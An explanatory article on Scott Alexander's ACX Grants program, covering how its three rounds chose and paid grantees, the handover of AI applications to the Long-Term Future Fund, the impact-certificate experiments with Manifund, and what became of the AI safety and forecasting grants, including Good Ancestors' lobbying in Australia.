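# ACX Grants: Scott Alexander's grant rounds and their AI alignment and forecasting grantees

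## The first round, 2021–2022: how projects were chosen and why AI applications went to another fund

ACX Grants is a grant program that the American blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander runs for readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The blog's subjects include reasoning, science, psychiatry, medicine, AI, economics and politics, according to *ACX Grants 2024* by Manifund, the charity that has handled the program's payments since its second round. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025) describes the program as microgrants for readers' charitable or scientific projects. These are small sums, mostly $5,000 to $100,000, that go to individuals or small teams after a short application. Alexander has held three rounds, with results announced in December 2021, early 2024 and October 2025. AI alignment, or AI safety (work on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing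 serious harm from them), has received a small share of the money, as has forecasting. In the first round, roughly half the money went to biology, medicine and public health.

In the original call for applications on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the program as plagiarism of Fast Grants, Helium Grants and the grant rounds of EA Funds. He put in $250,000 of his own, which came from subscriptions, gifts from rich patrons and the sale of a blog post as a crypto token. Alexander supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good, so he also addressed why the money should not simply go to fighting malaria. He argued that governments and billionaires already pay for the large and obvious opportunities. A donor with a few hundred thousand dollars can act like an angel investor, someone who puts private money into very young companies,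 and back projects too small or too odd for the big funders to notice. Some of these would finish a limited job with the seed money, and others would produce early results that bring in a larger funder.

In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, Alexander reported 656 applications and another $1.3 million from outside donors. The only donors who let him name them were Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the angel investor Misha Gurevich. Alexander listed 38 awards, so about 6% of applicants got money from him directly. The median award was $40,000. The smallest was $1,000 for a hazard symbol for hormone-disrupting chemicals, and the largest was $150,000 for oxfendazole, a drug against parasitic worms. The listed awards add up to $1,648,500, a little more than the $1.55 million implied by his two funding figures, possibly because some donors had raised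 their contributions at the last minute.

### From application to payment

Applicants filled in a form designed to take about fifteen minutes, and Alexander promised that the whole process would take them no more than an hour or two. He planned to read the forms, talk to people with good judgment, perhaps email or call the leading candidates, and announce winners within a few weeks of the deadline. This plan became unworkable when he received 656 proposals, on subjects ranging from neutrino physics to Ugandan pig farming.

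So Alexander recruited evaluators by field, most of them unpaid or nearly so. According to *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, his early 2022 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, effective altruist organizations lent him experts in global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future, and he found others for prediction markets and for research on how science works. He had no ready source of biology experts, so he put together a panel of five: an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a commenter on the blog, and a woman he had met at a party. One turned out to be a semi-professional grantmaker in biology and another a graduate student at Harvard. Alexander made all final decisions himself.

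The only statistics on the quality of the first round's judgments come from the biology panel. Its five members' opinions of the proposals correlated with each other at 0.55, while Alexander's own guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none). He took this as a sign that the panel was "picking up something real".

If 0.55 is the average correlation between pairs of members, the Spearman–Brown formula for pooling raters gives their combined rating a reliability of 5 × 0.55 / (1 + 4 × 0.55), or about 0.86. A second panel of similar people would have ranked the proposals in much the same order. This suggests that Alexander was right to stop relying on his own guesses in biology, but it doesn't show that the panel's ratings were accurate. People with the same training can share the same mistakes, and three of these five belonged to one circle of friends.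 To show that the panel could pick winners, Alexander would have had to compare the ratings with how the projects turned out, which he did not do. The result also doesn't apply to fields outside biology.

An average rating can also hide sharp disagreements. On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. Some of these disagreements were scientific, but others were about values. One evaluator admired an idea because it would let people do many new things with viruses, while another feared it would enable bioterrorism. The panel also overlooked some questions entirely. When the biologists recommended one company, Gurevich asked why it needed money from a blogger, since it had come through an incubator known for funding its teams well. An impressive executive had also disappeared from the company's recent reports. The science was sound, but an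 investor would have suspected that insiders had lost confidence. Alexander added Gurevich, one of the round's donors, to the evaluation team.

Alexander also had to decide how much to give each project. He had announced a ceiling of roughly $100,000 per grant, and many people asked for $50,000 to $100,000 regardless of what their project needed. He noticed that a dozen equal grants would make sense only if a dozen projects were equally good at using the next dollar, which is very unlikely. He still spread the money widely, and admitted that he did so partly because helping many causes felt good. At the end he cut the five or six weakest grants and gave their money to oxfendazole, which most evaluators thought was the most promising project, raising its award above his ceiling.

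Alexander then had to pay the grantees. PayPal's fees of 2–3% would take more than $1,000 from a $50,000 grant, and his bank capped wire transfers. The Centre for Effective Altruism took over most of the payments. As a registered charity, it could not fund political work or things that were hard to explain to the tax authorities, such as a researcher's time off to rethink a career, so Alexander paid for those himself. Charity law also did not let him donate to the Centre and choose where his donation went, so he had to keep his own share of the money separate.

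### ACX Grants + and ACX Grants ++

Applicants could tick two boxes to give a rejected proposal another chance. The first, ACX Grants +, let Alexander forward the proposal to foundations and wealthy people he knew. The second, ACX Grants ++, let him publish it on the blog, where any reader could fund it.

The forwarding began slowly, since few donors wanted to evaluate proposals over Christmas. When Alexander announced the results, he knew of only two projects on track to be funded this way. About a year later, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, he described two such awards, both from anonymous outside funders. One paid for a typist for the mathematician Saharon Shelah, who writes by hand. The other helped Luca De Leo, an applicant from Argentina, get started in AI safety research. These two bring the round's total of publicly described awards to 40.

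About 500 applicants had agreed to have their proposals published, but the proposals filled some 1,500 pages. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested a paragraph for each project, or one-sentence descriptions with links. Alexander chose something similar, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208* (2022) he reminded applicants to resubmit their proposals with a summary. The listings came out in parts, and the last had appeared by 11 February 2022, the date of Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *ACX Grants ++* (2022). He removed obvious trolls and a few businesses, and presented the remaining listings as free advertising for projects he could not fully fund.

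### The arguments of the 2022 retrospective

In his retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the grants with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that about $5,000 donated there would save one life, so the roughly $1.5 million raised for the round could have saved 300. By that standard, a $60,000 grant has to do as much good as saving twelve people, and a grant program half as good as malaria nets would in effect save 150 fewer lives. He also noted that the same money, at $10,000 each, could have lifted 150 struggling Americans out of debt or a miserable job.

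This benchmark shows what the money could otherwise have done, but it is much less useful for choosing between proposals, because their odds of success are so uncertain. Alexander's example was a $60,000 project to simulate how certain antibiotics work. He could not say whether its chance of leading to a new drug was 10%, 1% or 0.00001%. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives, a 10% chance makes the grant worth 1,000 lives in expectation, over eighty times the malaria benchmark, while a 0.00001% chance makes it worth a thousandth of one life. A funder who cannot narrow that range cannot tell whether the grant meets the benchmark.

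Alexander next argued that one funder's money "funges" against, or substitutes for, another's. If someone else would have funded a project anyway, a grant to it mostly saves that funder the expense. Let V be the good the project does, p the chance that someone else would have paid for it, and W the good the other funder does with the money saved. The grant then adds (1 − p)V + pW. In a field whose rich funders have cash to spare, p is high for any good project and W may be close to zero, so the grant adds very little however large V is. Alexander saw AI alignment this way in early 2022. He thought a really good charity in the field would have Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn competing to fund it. So if a global poverty proposal and an AI safety proposal were equally valuable, he should fund the first and pass the second to someone else.

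Everything here depends on p, and some of Alexander's evaluators went further in guessing at it. They argued that a capable applicant would know of the better-suited funder, so a refusal from that funder was strong evidence against the project. In some marginal cases, this argument persuaded Alexander not to give a grant. A reader on Astral Codex Ten replied, I think rightly, that the same logic should apply to Alexander's own refusals. He had turned down over 600 people, many of them, he said, for reasons unrelated to merit. If his refusals were weak evidence against a project, there is little reason to treat another funder's as strong evidence. A refusal from a specialist with plenty of money would mean more, but applicants seldom know why a funder turned them down.

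Funders also copy each other. Some applicants told Alexander that Patrick Collison, a billionaire founder of the payments company Stripe, had already given them money, and this moved them to the top of his list. Others asked for any token amount so that they could cite his approval to someone richer. If each funder relies on the previous one, an applicant can collect three or four endorsements that all rest on a single investigation, or on none. Well-known advisers can mislead funders in the same way. Alexander was astonished when one project listed the Harvard geneticist George Church as its adviser, but two more projects then did the same, and a panel member explained that Church finds it hard to say no. Alexander took modest precautions. He did extra work on some of the grants and warned publicly that nobody should treat his choices as expert judgment.

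Alexander argued that a small funder needs some comparative advantage to beat a large one. It may reach applicants whom the foundations never hear from, or raise money from people who would not give to a foundation. It may also judge certain grants better, because it knows a field from inside or holds values that no foundation shares. A funder who backs only well-credentialed people with famous supporters has none of these advantages, and anyone could apply that rule equally well. Alexander put most weight on finding applicants. Staff at large foundations had told him that they lacked good opportunities more than money, and he hoped that Open Philanthropy would one day give $10 million to a charity it had discovered through him.

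Readers on Astral Codex Ten disputed parts of this. One who had judged grant competitions doubted that opportunities were scarce, arguing that funders gain prestige from having many applicants to reject. The reader calculated that if 7% of 1,000 applications were good, funding those at $50,000 each would take $3.5 million, more than most programs have. Another questioned the $60,000 grant to Alice Evans, an academic writing a book on the history of gender norms, and asked where the comparative advantage lay in funding an established scholar who already had money from the economist Tyler Cowen. A third suggested a lottery among all the proposals Alexander would be happy to fund, which would have spared him the fine distinctions he trusted least.

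### Why the Long-Term Future Fund took the AI applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is an effective altruist fund that makes small grants, many of them for AI safety. It volunteered to judge every application related to AI or to the effective altruist and rationalist communities. The rationalists are a loose movement devoted to clearer reasoning, and many readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, belong to it. Alexander accepted the offer and passed these applications on without considering them further, explaining on the blog that the LTFF had more experience and more money than he did. Oliver Habryka and Asya Bergal of the LTFF took over the evaluation. Alexander later said that the LTFF had offered to fund every good AI proposal he received, and that another donor had then offered to take whatever the LTFF turned down.

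The handover follows from the argument about substitution, because Alexander's own money would have added little when a specialist fund was ready to pay. It also suited the LTFF. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 205*, Alexander quoted a manager at EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organization, who thought that a lack of good applications held the funds back more than a lack of money. Alexander added that bringing people to EA Funds had been one of his motives. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he wrote that he also hesitated to fund AI safety himself because such projects are hard to judge and he might have conflicts of interest.

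The LTFF's payout reports don't show how many AI applicants got money this way. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, list 34 grantees for the second half of 2021 and describe none of them as an ACX Grants applicant. The LTFF was still deciding when Alexander announced his results, so its awards would more likely fall in the next period. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, report 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out from January 2022 to April 2023, and they also connect none of the grants to ACX Grants. The six grants dated January 2022 were all for AI work and totaled about $160,000. Their timing is consistent with awards to ACX applicants, but the LTFF funded AI work every month. Many recipients are anonymous, and another 52 asked the fund to leave their grants out of its public reports.

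Luca De Leo appears in both Alexander's and the LTFF's reports. Bergal and colleagues list a $14,000 grant to De Leo in August 2022, for a year of study and a start in AI safety research, which closely resembles Alexander's description of De Leo's ACX Grants + award. But Alexander attributed that award to an anonymous outside funder, and neither he nor the LTFF mentions a connection, so these may be the same grant or two separate ones. No LTFF grant can be confidently traced to the handover from these reports.

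The promise to fund every good proposal also depended on what counted as "good" and how much money the LTFF had. The fund accepted 37% of the applications it received between January 2022 and April 2023. It raised its standard at the end of 2022, as money for such projects grew scarcer, and estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. Alexander's description of the field as having money to spare was reasonable when he wrote it, but it was out of date within a year.

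Alexander's own list still included AI safety after the handover. One of the 38 awards was $5,000, or 0.3% of the money, to help a doctoral student travel to interviews for computer science professorships. The announcement mentioned only an interest in effective altruism and existential risk, but the update on Astral Codex Ten shows that the student wanted a professorship in order to work on AI safety.

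### The forecasting awards

Alexander kept forecasting for himself, with Clay Graubard as evaluator, and spoke of wanting to improve the field's infrastructure. Astral Codex Ten lists four awards:

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nuño Sempere | Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, and a related Twitter bot | $10,000 |
| Nikos Bosse | A wiki about forecasting | $5,000 |
| Nathan Young | Questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, and links between forecasters and effective altruists | $5,000 |
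| James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen | A new prediction market, later called Manifold | $20,000 |

Together they total $40,000, or 2.4% of the $1,648,500, though they make up more than a tenth of the awards. At GiveWell's cost per life saved, the same money would have saved eight lives.

Manifold was the strangest of the four. A prediction market lets people bet on future events, and its prices serve as forecasts. Market operators usually take great care over who decides the outcome. The Grugetts and Chen proposed letting anyone post a question, however subjective, and rule on the answer with no appeal, in return for a small cut of the money traded. Alexander saw that this would reward people for building a reputation for honesty, but also for exploiting it with one false ruling. He admitted he had no idea how it would go.

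Alexander wrote in his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that forecasting was the field in which he had the best claim to expert judgment, but that the few people who knew more than he did about prediction markets tended to be grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. In February 2022, two months after he gave Manifold's three founders $20,000, the LTFF gave them $200,000. Linchuan Zhang, who investigated that grant for Bergal and colleagues, recommended it because of the team's quality and speed, and had heard very good reports from early users. Alexander's grant may have helped the founders get that far, or it may have paid for two months of work that they would have found the money for anyway. Zhang's notes do not mention the earlier grant. Chen, in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, valued the time Manifold had spent navigating effective altruist funders at about $3,000.

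## Impact certificates, Manifund and the second round, 2022–2024

After the first round, Alexander wanted to choose fewer of the projects himself. He hoped to replace his own judgment with an impact market, in which investors bet their own money on charitable projects and a charitable funder pays only for results. One of his partners in the scheme later guessed, in *What happened to impact markets*, that he "hated picking specific projects as winners himself". The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin had already written about impact markets.

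### How an impact market works

Someone with a charitable project divides it into impact certificates, which resemble shares, and sells them to investors to fund the work. Once the results are in, a retroactive funder decides what they are worth and buys the certificates at that price. Investors profit if the project succeeded and lose their money if it failed. In *Impact Markets* (2022), Alexander argued that this makes the funder's job much easier, because it is far simpler to see that penicillin worked than to predict that it would.

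Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a one-in-four chance of being judged worth $40,000, but is otherwise worth nothing. An investor who buys all the certificates for $10,000 will on average get back ¼ × $40,000 = $10,000 and break even, but will lose the whole stake three times in four. An investor who knows the field and puts the chance at one in two expects $20,000 back and will gladly fund the project.

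This assumes that the retroactive funder will pay. If investors put the probability of that at q, the certificates are worth q × $10,000. At q = 0.8, they sell for $8,000 and the project is $2,000 short. To bring the price back up to $10,000, the funder would have to offer $50,000 for a success instead of $40,000, and would get no more charity for the extra money. Founders who keep a quarter of the certificates also fall short, since they can raise only $7,500 even from investors who trust the funder completely.

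Whether the arrangement beats ordinary grants depends on how well the investors pick projects. Alexander imagined a large supply of malaria charities that each need $1 million, a quarter of which will succeed and do $5 million worth of good each. A foundation that can't tell them apart spends $4 million per success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million per success, so both gain if the foundation pays the investor between $2 million and $4 million for each success. If the investor picks no better than the foundation, there is no gain to share, and the foundation may have to pay extra to compensate the investor for the risk.

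### The annoying details

Most of Alexander's post covered practical problems, which its full title calls "the annoying details", and some had ready answers. For example, a charity that needs $1 million to build a factory can do nothing with $400,000, so nobody wants to buy the first certificates. Alexander proposed an assurance contract, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which buyers pay only if enough others commit to cover the whole cost. If a charity later wants to expand, it can sell separate certificates for the expansion, so that a failure there doesn't dilute the original backers' returns.

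He found it much harder to decide who should profit from an obviously good project. If it costs $1 million, will clearly be worth $5 million, and sells its certificates at cost, the fastest buyers make $4 million without contributing any judgment. An auction would send that money to the founders instead, which would encourage people to start charities but also make charity more expensive. One reviewer of the post mentioned an excellent AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary engineer's six-figure salary but whose work the big foundations might value at $10 million a year. A successful impact market could make the foundations pay more than ten times as much for the same research.

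As a compromise, Alexander suggested that investors compete by accepting a smaller share. The winner might pay the full $1 million for 21% of the certificates and collect $1.05 million if the project turned out to be worth $5 million. The founders would hold the other 79% as a mark of credit but could not sell them. He called this a hack and asked readers for something better.

The retroactive funder's budget and standards raised further problems. If Alexander promised $1 million in rewards and investors put in $10 million, they would get back an average of ten cents on the dollar. He could cap investment or recruit a foundation large enough to buy every success, but he preferred several funders because a single foundation might change its leadership or lose interest in malaria. Investors also need some idea of how much funders will pay for a success. A fixed rate, such as $1,000 per life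 saved, is clear, but it encourages people to optimize for the measure and is hard to apply to work such as lobbying against pandemics. One reviewer proposed that funders publish what they would have paid for past grants, including those of the first ACX round. Alexander left the method to the funders. He mainly had in mind Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX. The Future Fund collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

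A lawyer told Alexander that certificates were unregistered securities. In the United States he could sell them only to accredited investors, which in practice meant people earning more than $200,000 a year, and their purchases would not be tax-deductible. Alexander knew of no precedent on whether a charity could use its money to pay speculators.

Alexander's most serious ethical worry was that investors don't pay for harm. In his example, a $1 million project has a 75% chance of doing $5 million worth of good and a 25% chance of doing $100 million worth of damage. On average it makes the world about $20 million worse off. But an investor can lose only the stake and expects a payout of $3.75 million, so the project gets funded. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* makes this criticism at length and traces it to Ryan Carey. Alexander answered that retroactive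 funders should refuse to reward projects that had looked dangerous at the outset, and that the market could refuse to list them. He admitted that both measures bring back some of the expert judgment the market was supposed to replace, but he thought it was easier to spot a possible disaster than to predict a success.

### From Manifold to Manifund

The technology for the market came from Manifold, one of Alexander's first-round grantees. *What happened to impact markets* reports that Manifold received $500,000 from the Future Fund around April 2022 for a program that let users turn their play-money winnings into charitable donations. The program began as a side project, and Manifund grew out of it as a separate charity whose explicit task was to create impact markets.

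By late 2023 the forecasting conference Manifest, which grew up around Manifold, had drawn more than 200 people. Alexander later credited the team with creating about five new institutions in the time some grantees took to write a business plan, according to the *Manifund* page of an unofficial archive of his blog. In 2024 he remarked, also according to the archive, that Manifold's user numbers were relatively flat, which he took as evidence against his hope that forecasting would keep growing until policymakers noticed it. Austin Chen left Manifold that spring to concentrate on Manifund, while James and Stephen Grugett stayed. Manifund reported that by then the two organizations had separate finances and shared no employees.

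### The forecasting trial of 2023

Alexander and Manifold tried out the market in March 2023. They promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and accredited investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and the median of their valuations set the price. Alexander reported in *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* that these medians added up to $21,125 and that only one project had made its investors a profit. He and Chen thought the medians were too low for two projects they liked and raised the offers for both, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

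Investors as a group still lost money. Some of the payout went to founders who had kept certificates, and two of them alone were due about $4,300. That left less than $27,000 for the investors, a loss of at least 19%.

The most successful project was Max Morawski's workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Benjamin Cosman, an investor, had bought the whole project for $300. Morawski expected about ten students and got sixty, and the judges valued the result at $7,500, or 25 times what Cosman had paid. Because Morawski had sold everything, he received none of that money, but Alexander invited him to get in touch about recovering some expenses. The valuation was mostly a forecast, because nobody knew how many students would go on to donate or do useful work. One of Alexander's own rough calculations came out at $100,000.

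Devansh Mehta's project to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India was even harder to value because it was unfinished. One judge wanted to pay $50,000, the other four much less, and the median was $1,000. Alexander felt the judges had failed Mehta because they had ended up guessing whether a strange and ambitious plan would work. He offered to let Mehta and his main investor sell later, at a price between $0 and $10,000.

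The investors' choices did not impress Alexander either. They had spent $8,000 to subsidize betting on the prediction market Polymarket, more than they spent on any other project, and the judges couldn't see what this added. Nobody had invested in the Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander noted that in an ordinary grant round, the founder could have asked for his costs and received them.

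Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. It showed that he and Manifold could run such a market without anyone feeling cheated. But the case for impact markets depends on investors choosing projects better than the funder would, and Alexander thought these investors had chosen worse. The evidence is limited because the trial had only 18 projects, one buyer and a six-month wait.

Two other experiments went no better. Manifund let entrants in Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI sell shares in their possible prize money, but few people took part and none of the winning essays came through its site. From November 2023 to February 2024, Manifund ran a market for projects useful to Manifold's users and paid $16,000 to twelve of them. The best projects had found no investors beforehand, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

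### The direct grants of 2024

For the second round, Alexander planned to award ordinary grants first and then let applicants he turned down offer their projects on Manifund's market. He began with $250,000 of his own and $70,000 in outside pledges, and expected to make ten to fifteen grants. Other donors again gave much more than he had expected. One was James Grugett of Manifold, a first-round grantee.

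*ACX Grants Results 2024* (Alexander, 2024) listed 33 awards, which add up to $1,309,000. The median was $30,000, down from $40,000 in the first round, and five projects got the largest amount, $100,000. Manifund gave the total as $1.35 million. Alexander counted 34 funded proposals out of 351 when the market opened in March. The counts probably differ because two applicants who had agreed to work together shared one of the 33 awards. By either count, about 10% of applicants got a grant, compared with 6% in the first round.

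He had meant to keep away from AI alignment in this round. He said that he had been unable to evaluate several of the AI applications fully, and pointed those applicants to a grant program at OpenAI that was about to close. Even so, four of his awards went wholly or partly to work on AI, and a fifth went to forecasting:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors | Policy advocacy in Australia, including on AI safety | $65,000 |
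| Esben Kran, Apart Research | Helping new AI alignment researchers get started | $59,000 |
| Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono, Conceptual Boundaries Workshop | Further AI safety research by people at the workshop | $40,000 |
| Cillian Crosson, Tarbell Fellowship | Training for early-career journalists, mainly those covering AI | $32,000 |
| "S", an adviser to a European government | Manuals and workshops on forecasting for EU policymakers | $7,000 |

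The workshop had already covered its costs. Lakin and Miyazono planned to pass the money on to promising projects by participants, which appealed to Alexander because he would not have to pick the projects himself. After announcing the award to Apart Research, he promised to stick to his rule from then on. Good Ancestors continued advocacy that Nathan Ashby had led with Alexander's funding from the first round, and Ashby recommended Sadler. Its agenda had also covered pandemics and tax deductions for charities, so only part of the $65,000 counts as AI funding.

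The AI awards come to $131,000, or 10% of the total, excluding Good Ancestors, and $196,000, or 15%, including it. AI safety received 0.3% of the money in the first round, when the LTFF took nearly all the AI safety applications. Forecasting's share fell from 2.4% to 0.5%.

### The market of 2024

The market opened on 7 March 2024. About 140 rejected applicants had qualified and expressed interest, but Alexander reported that only 44 had completed the paperwork. The number of listed projects later rose to 53. Five retroactive funders agreed to consider the results: the LTFF, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the next round of ACX Grants. Together they gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, though none promised a fixed sum for certificates.

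They did agree on a rule for setting prices. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a funder that would have given a project $20,000 in advance at a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 after the project succeeded. In general, a funder willing to give G dollars at a probability of success p pays G/p for a success. An investor who puts in G and estimates the probability at r can expect to get back rG/p, and so expects a profit only if r is higher than p. This rewards investors for correctly identifying projects that the funder was too pessimistic about. But Alexander had already declined to fund nearly all the listed projects. If a funder would have given less than a project needed, an investor had to be more optimistic than the funder just to expect to break even.

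Manifund also changed the rules to get around securities law. Anyone could now invest, and the money was tax-deductible, but profits came as credit that investors could only give to charity. This opened the market to far more people but removed its original incentive, since investors who were good at spotting good projects could no longer get rich from it.

Alexander acknowledged the remaining risks. Most of the funders worked in narrow fields, so a project might have only one or two possible buyers. He would not buy a certificate that he valued at less than half its starting price, and he might run out of money or find that new applicants were better.

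Alexander didn't feel able to judge AI safety projects and preferred to leave them to the market. In his call for applications, he told people in that field that their projects might end up there even if they didn't want that. He also wrote that the market's failure to account for harm was especially dangerous in AI safety. The market therefore needed someone to screen these projects carefully. Manifund was to check projects before listing them, and the retroactive funders were to refuse any that had looked harmful at the start.

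Investors funded 12 of the 53 projects with about $50,000 in total, or about 4% of what Alexander gave out directly. The 12 included a public online Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a chatbot from a human, and a project called "Legal Impact for Chickens". According to Manifold's prediction market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the first year of a group called AI Safety Tokyo and a project to report news through prediction markets also met their minimums.

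Even that $50,000 overstates people's willingness to bet their own money. Halfway through, with interest low, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each $500 to invest. The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for this and added $5,000 for one volunteer whose comments he admired. The volunteers directed about $17,000, roughly a third as much as the market raised. They wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed the work, but some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing, and some disliked the idea of seeking profit from charity.

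Manifund also blamed the pool of projects, because Alexander had already funded the obviously good ones. In its review of early 2024, it was less enthusiastic about certificates than before and had not yet found a case where they led to better funding decisions.

The one-year waiting period was another weakness. A reader commenting on *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, Manifund's pitch to investors, pointed to one applicant who wanted money for a graduate degree and another who wanted to hand out books. The reader argued that funders would know little more about the value of either after a year, so investors would only be guessing at the funders' future guesses. Manifund replied that a year would at least show whether the student had got into a good program and whether the books had reached anyone. A funder would want to know this, but it is better evidence of whether people kept their promises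 than of whether the work did any good.

The twelve funded projects had a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors had bought roughly a quarter of the certificates. For the investors to break even as a group, the retroactive funders would have to value the projects at about $200,000 in total. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, the funders were to receive progress reports at the end of 2024 and then make their offers. In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), Alexander was still asking how to set those offers. He had promised to judge the projects by the same standards as new applications, but now thought the promise too vague to apply, because finished projects have a track record that new applications lack. He could ask his evaluators what the results were worth, or disguise the projects as new charities and see whether the evaluators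 would fund them, though he had trouble imagining the second option in practice.

Alexander (2025) announced the third round's winners in October 2025 in *ACX Grants Results 2025*, where he wrote that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet". None of the five funders appears to have published a payout since, so it is not known whether the 2024 investors gained or lost money.

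## What became of the AI and forecasting grants: the follow-up reports of 2022 and 2025

Alexander has published two reports on his grantees' progress. The first, in late 2022, covered the first round after about a year. For the second, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he asked the same people again in June 2025, along with the winners of the 2024 round. Both reports rely mainly on what the grantees chose to tell him.

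In 2022 he also asked grantees to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that the average was 6.5. He published 33 of the ratings; 24 were above 5 and five were below. He suggested three explanations: people had underestimated their chances when they applied, they were now exaggerating, or things really had gone better than expected. There was some support for the third, because the FTX Future Fund had since given several grantees much larger sums. Alexander thought that drawing attention to these projects might have been his program's most important result.

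A high rating turned out to say little about whether a project would last:

| First-round project | Self-rating, 2022 | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Sklar's drug-trial software | 10 | Dropped; the team moved to AI safety |
| Manifold | 9 | Active |
| Metaforecast | 8 | Online, occasionally maintained |
| Interviews for a professorship | 8 | Leads AI safety research at a university |
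| Luca De Leo's start in AI safety | 8 | Runs a university AI safety group |
| Nathan Young's forecasting questions | 6 | No news; on hold since 2022 |
| Forecasting wiki | 4 | Online, little activity |
| Lobbying in Australia | None published | Continued as Good Ancestors |

Twelve grants in the first two rounds went to AI safety or forecasting, counting De Leo's award from an outside funder and both grants for lobbying in Australia. All seven first-round recipients sent updates in 2022. In 2025 Alexander recorded no reply for five of the twelve, compared with 12 of the other 61 projects. His request had landed in many people's spam folders, so a missing reply is weak evidence that a project failed. Without replies, he had only a public website as a source for several of the AI grants.

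### Good Ancestors and Australian AI policy

In December 2021 Alexander gave Nathan Ashby, an experienced Australian political operative, $90,000 for a year of his time. Ashby could lobby for effective altruist causes or train others to do it. Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten that he had "no idea what to do with him right now".

Within a year Ashby and two colleagues had founded the Institute for Effective Policy. They were trying to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion disaster fund so that some of the money could go toward longer-term risks, and the government had invited them to a national summit on resilience. The group later became Good Ancestors under a new leader, Greg Sadler, who had spent fifteen years in and around the Australian public service. The second-round grant of $65,000 brought Alexander's total to $155,000.

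Good Ancestors told Alexander in 2025 that it had testified on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and that it was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence. Alexander credited the group with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organizations concerned with existential risk. He thought this alone went "a substantial way" toward paying back the cost of all the grants he had made.

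He argued that lobbying a medium-sized country was worthwhile because such countries have some say in international standards, and because AI companies will usually obey a rule from any sizable market if it isn't too burdensome. He also argued that AI safety has so little money compared with government programs that one national institute would noticeably enlarge the field.

Good Ancestors says it spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety. It looks for a "policy window", a moment when change is possible, then recruits unions, church groups and the media (its "outside game") and meets ministers and their advisers (its "inside game"). The group reports that its meetings with elected officials rose roughly tenfold over twelve months and that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions. It also says it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants can address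 catastrophic risks. The fund appears to be the disaster fund of 2022. The group says it cannot publish all of its evidence.

In November 2025, after Alexander's report, the Australian government announced a national AI Safety Institute, to open in early 2026. According to the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, the institute is meant to test new models, support regulators, and shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and binding safety standards for all companies that operate in Australia and build the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development, and report incidents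 quickly. The legislation has not yet passed.

Good Ancestors' strongest claim to credit is for the institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made the economic case for one to the Treasury ten months before the decision. Sadler was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that published an open letter from experts. But hundreds of experts and public figures called for an institute in March 2025, and the Business Council of Australia supported the idea too. Williams (2025) wrote in *'Bravo': Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* that the decision followed "years of advocacy from many AI experts". Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada already had institutes. HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) connects the plan to the 2024 Seoul AI summit declaration, whose signatories had promised to cooperate on AI governance. Good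 Ancestors may well have brought the institute forward or improved its design, but Australia would probably have founded one eventually.

The credit for the declaration is harder to defend. Alexander didn't say which declaration he meant, but Australia signed those of both the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the Seoul summit, along with the United States, Britain and Japan. Australia is a close ally of all three and would very likely have signed without any lobbying.

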